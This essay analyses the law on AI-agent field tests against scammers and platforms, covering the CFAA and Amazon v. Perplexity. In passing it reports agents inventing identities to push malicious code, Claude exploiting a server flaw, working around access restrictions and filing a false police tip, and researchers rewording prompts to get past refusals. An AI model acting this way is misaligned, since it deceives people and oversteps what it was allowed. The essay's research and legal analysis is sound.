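# Legal safe harbors for researchers who deploy AI agents to test misuse in the real world

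## Field tests with AI agents and the laws they can break

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, opening accounts or making payments, with limited human direction. In a field test, researchers run an agent against real people, markets or online services, rather than a simulation, to learn how criminals could misuse such systems, how scams and illicit markets work from the inside, and how well existing defences work. The operator is the researcher or institution that starts the agent and is responsible for it.

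Much of what an agent does in a field test looks like the misconduct under study. The agent gives a false name, uses fake accounts, and may try to buy things that are illegal to sell. Researchers who run such tests may therefore want a safe harbor, which is a rule or promise that protects people from specified legal consequences if they meet stated conditions. Computer security researchers already have several, but most of these depend on the consent of a system's owner or cover only the search for security flaws. They don't fit a test that targets a scammer, who hasn't consented and has no system that anyone wants to repair.

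### What a simulation leaves out

Laboratory work is safer and should usually come first. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten language models play a seller who offers free patio furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance. The same model played the buyer, under separate instructions. The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations. This is good evidence that many current models will run a common scam when asked. Squire does not present it as an estimate of how many people would fall for the scam, and it isn't one, because the buyers were told that they were in a simulation, which may have made them more cooperative. Sellers also suspected a test in 90 of the 934 conversations where Squire could read their reasoning, partly because a payment address ended in "example.com". The study covered only the conversation, and Squire points out that a working scam also needs a real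 listing, an account that survives content moderation and a way to move the money.

Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) calculated in *Cheap Date?* that mid-sized open models could cut the cost of a romance scam by more than 90% compared with human labour. They worked in a synthetic online environment, so the accuracy of the figure depends on how closely that environment resembles the real one.

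Researchers can study some kinds of misuse with volunteers. In the experiment behind *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), 22 participants texted for a week with two partners, a person and a language model they believed was a person. They complied with 46% of the model's requests and 18% of the human's. This provides some evidence about real trust, which simulated buyers cannot provide. But the participants had signed up for a study, and researchers cannot recruit a representative sample of scammers.

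Scammers also adapt. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) treats the encounter as a screening problem, in which a decoy has to get past the scammer's early suspicion before it learns anything useful, while both sides keep improving their AI. A simulated scammer stays as suspicious as its author made it. In *Victim as a Service* (2025), Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues observed real scammers' suspicion by running automated decoys on social networks. Most conversations contained questions probing whether the victim was real, and one in five included a request for a selfie. When a scammer revealed a cryptocurrency address, it typically came about 74 messages in. Other sources miss these details because hobbyists' videos favour short scams, victims give their accounts afterwards, and payment records leave out the conversation.

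Not every field test is justified. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025) argues that researchers may use deception only where less deceptive methods would not work. A researcher who could answer the same question in the laboratory has little justification for a field test.

### Three examples

In the decoy case, an agent poses as a victim. The operator gives it a social media profile, such as that of a widowed bookkeeper in her sixties, and waits for a stranger to write. Over several weeks the agent chats about work and the weather, follows the stranger to a private messaging app, hears a pitch for an investment and asks where to send the money. It sends no money, and the operator keeps the transcript and the account details.

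In the purchase case, an agent tries to buy a forbidden item, such as counterfeit opioid pills, from an illicit market. It finds a seller, haggles and obtains a payment address. The operator then has to decide whether the agent pays and, if it does, what happens to the parcel. *The Imitation Game* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study of illicit video chats on Telegram, ended each conversation just before that decision, once the seller disclosed a way to pay. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) avoided the decision by testing browser agents at a simulated checkout.

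In the platform case, an agent opens twenty accounts on a lawful online marketplace and posts listings that carry the usual marks of fraud. The agent's operator records how many listings the platform catches and how quickly, then removes the rest before anyone pays. This tests the platform and may involve no criminals, but ordinary shoppers can come across the listings.

### The stages of a field test

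Reviewing a field test stage by stage is useful because the legal trouble is often not where researchers expect it. Xiao and her co-authors took care to avoid breaking anti-hacking law when they planned a study of online age checks. They then found that their actual obstacle was anti-fraud law, since the plan involved showing the system false information and identity cards.

The operator first obtains a model to play the part, a step that can raise issues of contract law. AI developers publish usage policies, and breaching one also breaches the terms of service, so the developer can close the account or sue, as Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues explain in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Operators have a reason to breach these policies when a model refuses to play its part. Yao and colleagues replaced explicit words with milder ones so that the model would keep responding.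 An operator can instead use an open-weight model, whose files anyone may download, and run it without a developer's account, though a licence may still impose conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a better arrangement than most operators because it can disable developers' filters as a trusted testing partner, according to its *Incident Report* (2026).

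Opening accounts again raises contract-law issues, through the platform's terms of service, and identity-fraud issues if the agent presents false documents. This stage can involve considerable concealment. Spokoyny and colleagues gave each invented person a separate residential internet connection to avoid bans, and got phone numbers for verification from an outside service.

Anti-hacking law, chiefly the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the United States, governs how an agent gains access to a system. If the agent gets past a technical barrier such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors), the part of copyright law that forbids breaking digital locks may also apply.

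A test that deceives the other side can break fraud and impersonation laws. If it involves paying or receiving goods, it can also break criminal laws on the goods themselves and on moving criminal money. Yao and colleagues note that merely offering to pay for the chats they studied can fall under solicitation or prostitution laws in some places.

Recording and storing data can raise issues under wiretapping, privacy and data protection law, since a decoy collects voice notes, photographs and bank details as well as text. Publishing the findings can raise issues under defamation and confidentiality law. Releasing the agent's code raises separate issues. Xiao and colleagues point out that American copyright exemptions for researchers can cover breaking a digital lock without covering distributing a tool that does it.

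The table sets these stages against the parties who might act on them. The entries are possibilities, and many are remote.

| Stage | The state | The platform | The AI developer | A target or bystander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining a model | Seldom involved | Seldom involved | Closes the account; sues over its terms | Seldom involved |
| Opening accounts | Charges over false documents | Bans the accounts; sues over its terms | Objects to impersonation | Complains that a profile uses their name or face |
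| Gaining access | Hacking charges | Hacking, copyright or contract claim | Objects to automated intrusion | Hacking claim, if they own the computer |
| Deceiving the other side | Fraud charges | Bans the accounts | Objects to deceptive use | Claim for deceit |
| Paying or receiving goods | Charges over the goods or the money | Payment firm closes the account | Objects to illegal use | Claim for a resulting loss |
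| Recording and storing | Wiretapping charges; regulator's fine | Claim over data collection | Seldom involved | Privacy claim |
| Publishing | Charges over certain data or tools | Confidentiality claim | Confidentiality claim | Defamation or privacy claim |

### Who can act against the operator

Only the state can prosecute, and it may have its own reasons to dislike a study. Xiao and colleagues recount that in 2021 the governor of Missouri threatened criminal action against someone who had revealed that a state website was leaking private data.

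A platform can sue a researcher, but it rarely needs to because it can shut the researcher out, as Meta did to a New York University group that was gathering data on how it handled political advertising. Researchers have little legal right to be on a private platform, so shutting them out is quick and hard to contest. AI developers can do the same to anyone who depends on their models. Longpre and colleagues report that developers have suspended researchers' accounts without warning, justification or a chance to appeal.

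The target is the person or business on whom the agent is practising. A scammer who sued would have to give a name and explain the business, so a claim from that quarter seems unlikely. (Operators should not take this as a licence. Spokoyny and colleagues cite evidence that much of the labour behind long-running investment scams is forced, so the person typing may be a trafficking victim.)

Bystanders are a far bigger problem for me-too defences, because they have done nothing wrong and have no reason to stay silent. A bystander is anyone affected by a field test who is neither a researcher nor a wrongdoer, such as a person who mistypes a number and reaches the decoy, or a shopper who spends an evening asking about a fake listing. In July 2026, AISI found that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had acted against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given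 the agents internet access but had not meant to run a field test. One agent invented several identities to pressure the volunteer maintainer of a software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. GitHub, which hosts the project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms.

### Liability, intent and authorization

Criminal liability means that the state may punish someone with a fine or prison after proving guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Civil liability means that a private party may obtain compensation or a court order, on a lower standard of proof. One act can lead to both, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act provides for both. In a civil suit over terms of service, the recoverable damages are typically at or near zero if the research did no serious damage to the site, according to Xiao and colleagues. A criminal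 conviction can do the researcher harm even when the site suffered no serious damage, and a graduate student on a visa stands to lose more from one than a tenured professor. Research can also end before any civil suit or conviction, because universities, funders and publishers may back away from work that someone has merely called unlawful.

Serious crimes usually require intent, which is what the accused meant to do. Wire fraud, the broadest of the American federal fraud offences, requires a deception that matters to the victim, an intent to defraud, the use of interstate communications, and a scheme that would make the victim lose money or property if it worked. The operator of a decoy has a decent defence because they don't intend to take the scammer's money. But intent is separate from motive, so an operator who tells an agent to buy opioid pills intends to buy them, however good the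 reason.

Agents complicate this because they improvise. Squire gave the simulated sellers no phone number, and several made one up when a wary buyer asked. AISI never told its agent to deceive anyone. An operator who gave no such instruction can truthfully deny intending the lie, which helps against a fraud charge but much less against a negligence claim, which depends on whether the operator took reasonable care. Now that AISI has published its account, operators will also find it harder to argue that such behaviour was unforeseeable.

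Under anti-hacking law, whether access to a computer system is lawful depends on authorization, which is permission from whoever controls the system. An agent that talks to a scammer on WhatsApp is using WhatsApp's computers, so it needs WhatsApp's permission, not the scammer's. In the purchase case, the computer may belong to the criminals who run the market.

Xiao and colleagues observe that consent from the target of the research would remove most of the legal risk. In the decoy and purchase cases, an operator cannot get that consent without ending the test. In the platform case, an operator could ask, but a platform that knows about the test may watch for the test accounts or try to steer the study.

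### The five parts of a safe harbor

A safe harbor must specify who is protected, for which acts, against whom, on what conditions, and with what legal force. A gap in any of these can leave an operator exposed to legal action.

Longpre and colleagues propose that AI developers voluntarily commit to protecting people who test their released systems for public-interest safety research in good faith. A developer would promise not to sue these researchers (a legal safe harbor) or suspend their accounts (a technical one), provided they follow set rules on disclosing the flaws they find. In the decoy case, this promise would help when researchers obtain a model, but it would not bind WhatsApp, a prosecutor or the person at the other end of the chat.

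The US Department of Justice's 2022 charging policy sets out which hacking cases federal prosecutors should decline. It protects anyone, affiliated with a university or not, but only for good-faith security research, which means accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. Running a decoy on WhatsApp does not test for a security flaw in it, so the policy does not cover the act, however careful the operator has been. Testing a marketplace's fraud controls is a closer case, because a hole in them is arguably a security flaw. Even then, the policy would restrain only federal prosecutors bringing hacking charges and would not stop the marketplace from suing. The department can also withdraw the policy, whereas a statutory defence binds the courts until the legislature changes it.

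## What researchers have already done with agents among scammers

Several teams have already run the decoy case on real scammers, with no safe harbor written for it. Their work is a form of scambaiting, in which someone poses as a victim to waste a scammer's time or learn how the scam works. Hobbyists have long done this by hand. *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) traces the automated version to scripted programs such as Lenny, which stalled phone scammers with recorded clips, and Re:Scam, which the New Zealand online safety organization Netsafe built to answer scam emails. Language models can improvise replies, so one team can now keep up hundreds of long conversations.

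### Waiting for the scammer to write

Spokoyny and colleagues at the University of California San Diego designed their system, CHATTERBOX, so that the scammer always writes first. They created accounts for 37 invented people on the social networks Truth Social and Bluesky. The accounts liked and reposted popular content so that scammers would come across them. Between 7 July and 25 August 2025, 4,725 accounts made contact, and the team conversed with 568 of them. Apart from the shortest exchanges, the conversations averaged 44 messages over about eight days. The longest ran to 487 messages over 46 days.

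In one pilot conversation, the agent played Jason, a 53-year-old software engineer. A stranger who claimed to be a Ukrainian beautician praised his posts, moved him to WhatsApp after five days, sent photographs and daily greetings, and steered the conversation to Bitcoin. On the twelfth day, the stranger pressed him to install a trading app from outside the official app store. The team ended the conversation after 28 days without installing anything, and the scammer wrote that they were worried about him.

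A person decided whether CHATTERBOX should answer each new account, approved the first ten exchanges, and ended any conversation that did not clearly look like a scam. The model could then reply by itself but had to stop for a human check after every ten further messages from the scammer. It also needed approval before sending a picture or moving to another app. If the other party stopped writing, CHATTERBOX stopped too.

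These rules mostly protect bystanders. Spokoyny and colleagues accept that a stranger could still reach the system by mistake, but ten supervised exchanges give the team a fair chance of noticing. Waiting also makes it harder to accuse the researchers of talking an innocent person into a crime. However, the approach produced few payment details, partly because these scams develop slowly. A cryptocurrency address appeared in 2.9% of the conversations.

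### Writing to the scammer first

Yao and colleagues took the opposite approach with LURE, which looked for people selling explicit video chats on Telegram. They found 120 likely sellers across 98 groups and channels and wrote to all of them, usually asking what the service cost. They counted 53 sellers as engaged, but 15 of those never answered. Of the 38 who did, 30 disclosed a way to pay and 8 broke off contact. The published success rate of 56.6% is 30 out of 53. The rate would be 79% among sellers who replied, or 25% among everyone the team contacted.

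Yao and colleagues also could not tell how many of these people were scammers, because they bought nothing. They chose the market because criminals use such chats for blackmail, but a seller who names a price may intend to provide what the advertisement offers. Some of the targets may simply have been sex workers, and deceiving them is harder to justify than deceiving fraudsters.

Siadati and colleagues analysed messages from a company's email system. The company took 2,638 addresses from spam traps and other scambaiting platforms and wrote to them over about five months under ten false identities. It got replies from 1,285 (48.7%). About half of the addresses that did not reply were already inactive.

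The paper's abstract gives a disclosure rate of about 32%, the share of conversations in which the scammer revealed financial details such as a bank account. That figure leaves out the scammers who never replied. Of all 2,638 addresses, 466 (17.7%) led to a disclosure. The paper counts 1,285 scammers who replied, which would make the rate 36%, but elsewhere it describes 1,170 addresses as silent, which leaves 1,468 and gives the 32%. The safest summary is that about a third of the scammers who replied revealed financial details. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, which shares three authors with the study, also treats the figure as conditional on a reply. It uses the email data to inform a simulation and reports no new deployment.

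In *Anansi*, Pitumpe and Rahmati (2026) describe a larger deployment against fake job offers sent by text message. From April 2025 to January 2026, their system tried to contact 7,028 phone numbers, nearly all from public sites where people report scams, and 1,901 replied. Browser agents then registered on the fake job sites and asked "customer support" where to send a deposit. The system stopped writing once it had a cryptocurrency address. The team estimates that the wallets it identified had received $12.3 million.

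Researchers who take numbers from public reports risk texting people who have no part in the scam, a risk that CHATTERBOX largely avoids. People mistype numbers, and scammers can fake or abandon them. Pitumpe and Rahmati list 692 of the numbers they tried as delivery failures because they were landlines. Landlines are an odd source for mass text messages, so these also suggest that some reported numbers belonged to uninvolved people. The agent's texts usually can't reach a landline, but they can reach someone whose mobile number was wrongly reported.

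### Models that refused the victim's role

Safety training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, often hindered this research. Spokoyny and colleagues first used OpenAI models and Meta's Llama 3, which often refused to reveal the invented person's details or do what the scammer asked. The models' replies were also long and unnatural, and some scammers asked whether they were talking to an AI. For a while the team had people choose the best of several draft replies, but this took too much labour. They eventually switched to two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which followed instructions better and refused less.

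Yao and colleagues stayed with OpenAI's GPT-4. When it refused, their system reworded the instructions and tried up to three times. This is the weaker legal position, because an operator who rewords a request after a refusal can hardly claim not to have known that the developer might object. Using an open-weight model avoids that dispute, unless a company that hosts it imposes its own terms. These experiences date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may refuse different requests.

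Some researchers avoid fieldwork altogether. *Game of Phones* (2026) used language models as both the phone scammer and the decoy, to avoid engaging real scammers or deceiving potential victims. The study still had ethics approval, and the paper reports that it complied with the model providers' terms.

### Supervision, money and records

The table compares the four deployments. Its last column lists only the protection that each paper describes.

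| Deployment | Who wrote first | Human review | Money paid | Data | Legal cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHATTERBOX (Spokoyny and colleagues) | The scammer | First ten exchanges, then regular checks | None reported | Transcripts kept without contact details | Ethics board |
| LURE (Yao and colleagues) | The researchers | Every message | None | Deleted after the study | Ethics board and a law professor |
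| Email system (Siadati and colleagues) | The company | Every message | None reported | Account details passed to banks and authorities | Statement that the company obeyed US law |
| Anansi (Pitumpe and Rahmati) | The researchers | Monitoring, with staff stepping in | None reported | Some usernames and wallet addresses published | Ethics board |

People supervised all of these agents. Siadati and colleagues call one of the email system's two modes "LLM-only", but a person still read each message before it went out. In the other mode, staff could edit the drafts, and they sent 69% of them unchanged. Yao and colleagues kept their study small because they had to read everything. The four deployments therefore offer little evidence about what an unsupervised agent would do among scammers. A lawmaker relying on them could defend a safe harbor for supervised agents much more easily than one for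 autonomous agents.

None of the four teams reports paying a scammer, so they all avoided the harder law on test purchases. But the email system did promise payment. One of its stock phrases was "let me know where to send the money", and a false promise like that makes fraud law relevant. An agent may also be offered money. The job scammers that Pitumpe and Rahmati studied often offered $3 to $15 for a first batch of tasks, to build trust, and an agent that accepted could end up holding money stolen from someone else. Some of the tasks were to like YouTube videos or subscribe to channels, so an agent that did them could also be manipulating a lawful platform.

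The teams differed most in how they handled data. Yao and colleagues saved none of the photographs they received and deleted everything else when they finished. This protects the sellers but prevents anyone from rechecking the results. Spokoyny and colleagues kept their transcripts but removed contact details and avoided identifying any scammer. They relied on this to argue that the study should cause its subjects no tangible injury.

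The company behind the email system wanted its data acted on, so it passed account details to the authorities and to financial institutions, which can freeze the accounts. This could prevent losses, but it can also hurt bystanders. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* points out that stolen money often passes through the accounts of people whom scammers recruited through job offers or romance scams, and who don't know the money is stolen. Storing scammers' profile pictures raises a similar problem, because most of the pictures show people uninvolved in the scams. Pitumpe and Rahmati traced 22 of the 25 pictures they tested to genuine social media profiles.

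### What an ethics board can and cannot do

An ethics board, which American universities call an institutional review board, reviews research on people before it begins. It can reject a study, demand changes, allow deception and waive informed consent, the usual requirement that participants know about the research and agree to it. The boards that reviewed CHATTERBOX and Anansi both waived consent. They judged the risk to participants minimal, and a scammer who knew about the study would not behave normally.

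Spokoyny and colleagues told their board that scammers had not agreed to take part and that the study would deceive them, but argued that the public interest in understanding these scams outweighed both concerns. That seems right for a willing fraudster who loses a few hours. Pitumpe and Rahmati add that a fake victim exposes scammers only to what they would meet in their ordinary work. Their argument holds only if the person who receives the message is a scammer, so it doesn't cover someone whose phone was wrongly reported.

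It is also less convincing for scammers who are forced to work. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* reports interviews with 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, including 115 low-level scammers, most of them survivors of trafficking. The researchers found participants partly through charities and survivor networks, so the sample can't show what share of all scammers are forced. But if supervisors punish poor results, a forced worker may suffer for the hours an agent wasted. The interviewers could limit the study to volunteers who were physically safe and mentally stable, but the operator of a decoy can't check whether a scammer is either.

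The board's approval is no defence to a criminal charge. The board applies research ethics rules on behalf of an institution, and it has no power to permit a crime or bind a prosecutor or a court. A waiver of consent releases researchers from an ethical duty to ask, but it does not count as the scammer's consent, so it does not satisfy a recording law that requires everyone in a conversation to agree. The platform's terms also continue to apply, and the board cannot change them. Pitumpe and Rahmati complain that Meta makes no specific provision for research through WhatsApp's programming interface.

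Approval can still help in court because it leaves a dated record of what the researchers planned and which precautions they promised, written before anyone had a reason to make excuses. An operator accused of intending to defraud someone, or of failing to take reasonable care, could use that record in their defense. But if the protocol promises human review of every message and the agent sent some without it, the other side can use the written promise against the operator.

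Boards concentrate on risks to the people under study, so researchers need legal advice as well. Only Yao and colleagues described getting any. A professor at their university's law school guided them throughout on privacy, consent and sensitive data. They were advised that sellers of adult services often post explicit pictures publicly and may not regard them as private. Such advice may help show good faith, but it gives no immunity either.

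Companies may have even less outside scrutiny. American rules on human research mainly bind institutions that take federal money, so a company that pays for its own scambaiting generally doesn't need an ethics board's approval. Siadati and colleagues don't mention such a board. They state that the company operated "fully within the bounds of U.S. law", but cite no statute or legal opinion. None of the four papers reports a prosecution or a lawsuit, which is only mildly reassuring because the absence of a case doesn't establish that the conduct was lawful.

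## How anti-hacking law treats an agent and its operator

If anyone took one of these teams to court over how its agent got into a computer, the case would probably rest on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986 with human intruders in mind. When software chooses the steps, a court first has to decide who intruded. The first federal appeals court to answer that question did so in August 2026, and its answer is awkward for people who run field tests.

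### What the statute forbids

The most relevant part of the CFAA applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, or exceeds authorized access, and so obtains information from a protected computer.

Access means entering a computer system or a particular part of one. It must be intentional, so a person who enters a system by accident commits no offence. A person acts without authorization if they have no permission to enter at all, and exceeds authorized access if they may use the computer but enter a part that is closed to them. Reading something on a screen counts as obtaining information. The term "protected computer" includes practically anything connected to the internet.

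The statute has no exception for computers that criminals own. An agent that guesses the password to a scam site's control panel has still accessed a protected computer without permission.

A basic violation is a misdemeanour, punishable by up to a year in prison. It becomes a felony, punishable by up to five years, if the offender acted for private financial gain, took information worth more than $5,000, or meant to further another crime or civil wrong. The last condition is a risk for operators of decoys, because their work consists of deceiving people and a prosecutor could argue that the access served a fraud.

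Private parties can also sue under the same wording. The law firm Cooley writes in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* that a platform must prove the elements above and a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of investigating an intrusion counts towards that loss, so a platform whose engineers spend a week tracing twenty strange accounts could reach $5,000 without any other harm.

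### Terms of service, gates and warning letters

Almost every field test breaks some platform's terms of service, so researchers' legal risk depends largely on whether breaking those terms can make access illegal. Three cases address this question.

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. He had a valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court threw out his conviction by six votes to three. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the court held that people exceed authorized access when they obtain information from areas that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for an improper purpose. The justices compared access to a gate that is either up or down.

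This helps researchers, because platforms usually object to a field test's purpose. For example, a marketplace lets anyone open an account, but it would dislike the operator's reason for opening one. However, the justices left open, in a footnote, whether only a technical barrier can make access unauthorized, or whether a contract can too.

The academics in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) wanted to use fake profiles to test whether job websites discriminate by race or sex. The sites' terms prohibited such profiles, so the academics feared prosecution and sued the government. Judge John Bates, of the federal district court in Washington, held that merely breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). He reasoned that such terms give poor warning of what is criminal, because few people read them and sites can change them at will, and that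 criminalizing violations would let every website write its own criminal law. Since the research plan was lawful under the statute, Bates dismissed the case as moot.

Apart from the AI, *Sandvig* closely matches the platform case. The Justice Department's 2022 charging policy takes a similar position on terms of service. But *Sandvig* is one district judge's decision, which other courts need not follow. It does not protect against contract claims. It also concerned only published terms, and nobody had personally told the researchers to stay out.

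Power Ventures ran a website that gathered a person's social media accounts in one place. Facebook users gave it their logins, and Power used their accounts to spread a promotion for itself. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's internet addresses, but Power switched to new addresses and carried on. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, said that breaking terms of service does not by itself violate the anti-hacking law. But it held that a platform may withdraw permission even from a company whose users have willingly shared their passwords, so Power's access after the letter was unauthorized, as the law firm Jones Day recounts in *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

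An operator's legal position can therefore change suddenly. In the platform case, the agent's twenty accounts break the marketplace's terms from the first day, but under *Sandvig* that alone is not a crime. If the marketplace's lawyers then write to the university telling the project to leave, opening a twenty-first account is probably unauthorized access, at least in the western states.

An account ban is harder to classify. An automated notice addressed to a fictional bookkeeper does little to warn the university behind the account. But an agent that replaces every banned account from a new internet connection is behaving much as Power did. The separate residential connections that Spokoyny and colleagues used seem defensible as a precaution, but they would be very hard to defend after a warning letter. Operators should also decide in advance who reads the platform's messages. If the agent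 files away a letter sent to its inbox, a court might well decide that the operator had received it.

### *Amazon v. Perplexity*, step by step

In *Power Ventures*, nobody spent much time on who had accessed Facebook's computers. The question of who had accessed a company's computers became central in a dispute over Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet's optional agent, the Assistant, can shop on a user's behalf.

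Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string (text that identifies the software) that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, then sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and California's equivalent law.

Amazon's case closely resembled *Power Ventures*, and the trial judge agreed. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. She found that Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts without Amazon's permission, and that the shoppers' permission did not change that. She also called the question a close one, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit put it on hold in mid-March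 for the length of the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

On August 4, three Ninth Circuit judges vacated the injunction. They began their reasoning with the route the data takes. When a shopper asks the Assistant to find something, the browser on the shopper's own computer fetches a page from Amazon. The Assistant sends a screenshot of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating it. The shopper's browser then sends the resulting requests to Amazon. Perplexity's servers and Amazon's never communicate with each other.

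Perplexity had not entered Amazon's computers directly, but Amazon argued that it had done so through the Assistant, because Perplexity's servers were steering it. The judges disagreed, because looking at pictures of a page and sending directions does not amount to gaining access. They also concluded that the Assistant could not be the intruder, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". It was therefore the shopper who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

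The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applies in a civil suit too, because the same words define the crime. The judges feared that, under Amazon's theory, ordinary shoppers might face prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one. California's statute defines access more broadly, but the court still had to look for a person who gained or caused it.

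Power lost where Perplexity won because Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook, whereas everything the Assistant did passed through the shopper's machine. This is a thin basis for deciding the two cases differently, and the judges seem to have known it. They wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

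ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the court did not rule on whether the access was authorized or whether Amazon had proved its loss. The court expressly left open whether a developer with more control over its agent would itself be accessing the site, and whether Perplexity might owe damages under other laws. In a footnote, it preserved Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service. Because this was an appeal over a preliminary injunction, the court found only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far.

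On August 18, Amazon asked for a larger group of the court's judges to rehear the case, as Yona reported for the legal website FindLaw. Amazon argued in its petition that the ruling had weakened site owners' ability to set terms for AI agents that enter secure systems, as MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* describes. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, backed the request. It said the decision "creates profound uncertainty about when the operator of an agentic AI tool answers" for the agent's conduct, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court turned Amazon down on September 10, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported, so the August ruling stands and the case continues in the trial court.

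### Where the ruling leaves an operator

Perplexity escaped the hacking claim because its customers were the ones using the tool. In a field test, the operator is the one using it. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, asks whether a victory for Perplexity leaves its users open to hacking claims from Amazon. That risk is small for an ordinary shopper but greater for a university team with twenty false accounts.

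The outcome probably depends on how the operator sets up the agent. Of the three common arrangements in the table, only the first resembles the one the Ninth Circuit considered.

| Arrangement | Machine that contacts the site | Who probably accesses it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent works in a browser on a researcher's laptop, and an AI developer's servers send it instructions | The researcher's | The researcher |
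| The agent and an open-weight model both run on a university server | The university's | The university, the researcher in charge, or both |
| An AI developer runs both the model and the browser in its own data centre | The developer's | Undecided: the developer, the researcher, or both |

Running the agent on a server removes the intermediary that saved Perplexity, the user's device. Ropes & Gray warn that a system that queries another company's servers directly may get a different result. Wilson Sonsini therefore advise companies to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites that their tools visit. An operator can't really follow that advice, because there is no customer to make the connection instead. Recruiting volunteers to run the agent on their own laptops would move the access, and perhaps the liability, to the volunteers, so no ethics board should allow it.

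Under the third arrangement, the ruling gives AI developers a reason to be wary. A developer that only returns instructions resembles Perplexity, but one that also hosts the browser connects to the site itself. Goldman suspects that a provider that does too much for its users will cross an "undefined and currently invisible line" and become legally responsible. A cautious developer might therefore prohibit field tests with its hosted agents.

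Accessing a computer is an offence only if the operator lacks authorization. In the decoy case, the operator usually has it, at least at first, because WhatsApp admits anyone with a phone number. Sending a message to the scammer's phone does not amount to accessing the phone.

This changes once the agent visits the scammer's own website. Pitumpe and Rahmati sent agents to register on fake job sites, which were open to them because the sites wanted as many victims as possible to sign up. If such an agent had found a flaw in the site and used it to download the list of victims, it would have accessed data that was closed to it. The statute treats this as hacking even though the list might be very useful to the police, and the operator would need to show that they never meant it to happen.

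### When the agent does something nobody asked for

The Ninth Circuit could avoid that problem because the case was about whether Perplexity had gained access. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group whose brief the judges relied on, observes that questions about an AI's "intent" had no bearing on that issue. In the example the judges considered, the Assistant looked for a product because a shopper had asked for it, but agents in tests have followed instructions less closely.

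On October 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes four kinds of unintended actions its Claude models had taken on real websites. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web-reading tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal effects outside the company.

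Anthropic had set a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder, had a Philadelphia police form for tips. Late on July 18, the model submitted a tip saying it might have information and had seen "someone matching the description" nearby. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, open accounts, give out personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the company's admission that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

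The false tip attracted the most attention, but it raises little issue under anti-hacking law. The police want the public to fill in that form, so access to it was open. A charge of making a false report would also be hard to sustain, because such offences generally require the person to know that the information is false, and nothing suggests that anyone at Anthropic knew the tip existed.

The server break-in is the serious case. A person who deliberately used a flaw to run commands on someone else's machine would clearly violate the CFAA, but here the model chose to do it. If the model is legally a tool, as the Ninth Circuit held the Assistant to be, it has no intent that the statute recognises, and a prosecutor would have to prove that a person had the intent. An operator who neither wanted nor expected the break-in has a good defence to the charge of intentional access.

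That defence is narrower than it looks. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, tried to show how weak computer security was by releasing a program that copied itself from computer to computer, partly by exploiting security flaws and guessing passwords. It spread far faster than he had planned and crashed machines across the country. Morris argued that he had not meant to do damage, but in *United States v. Morris* (1991) an appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended the unauthorized access. The statute as it then stood did not require prosecutors to prove that he also intended the damage.

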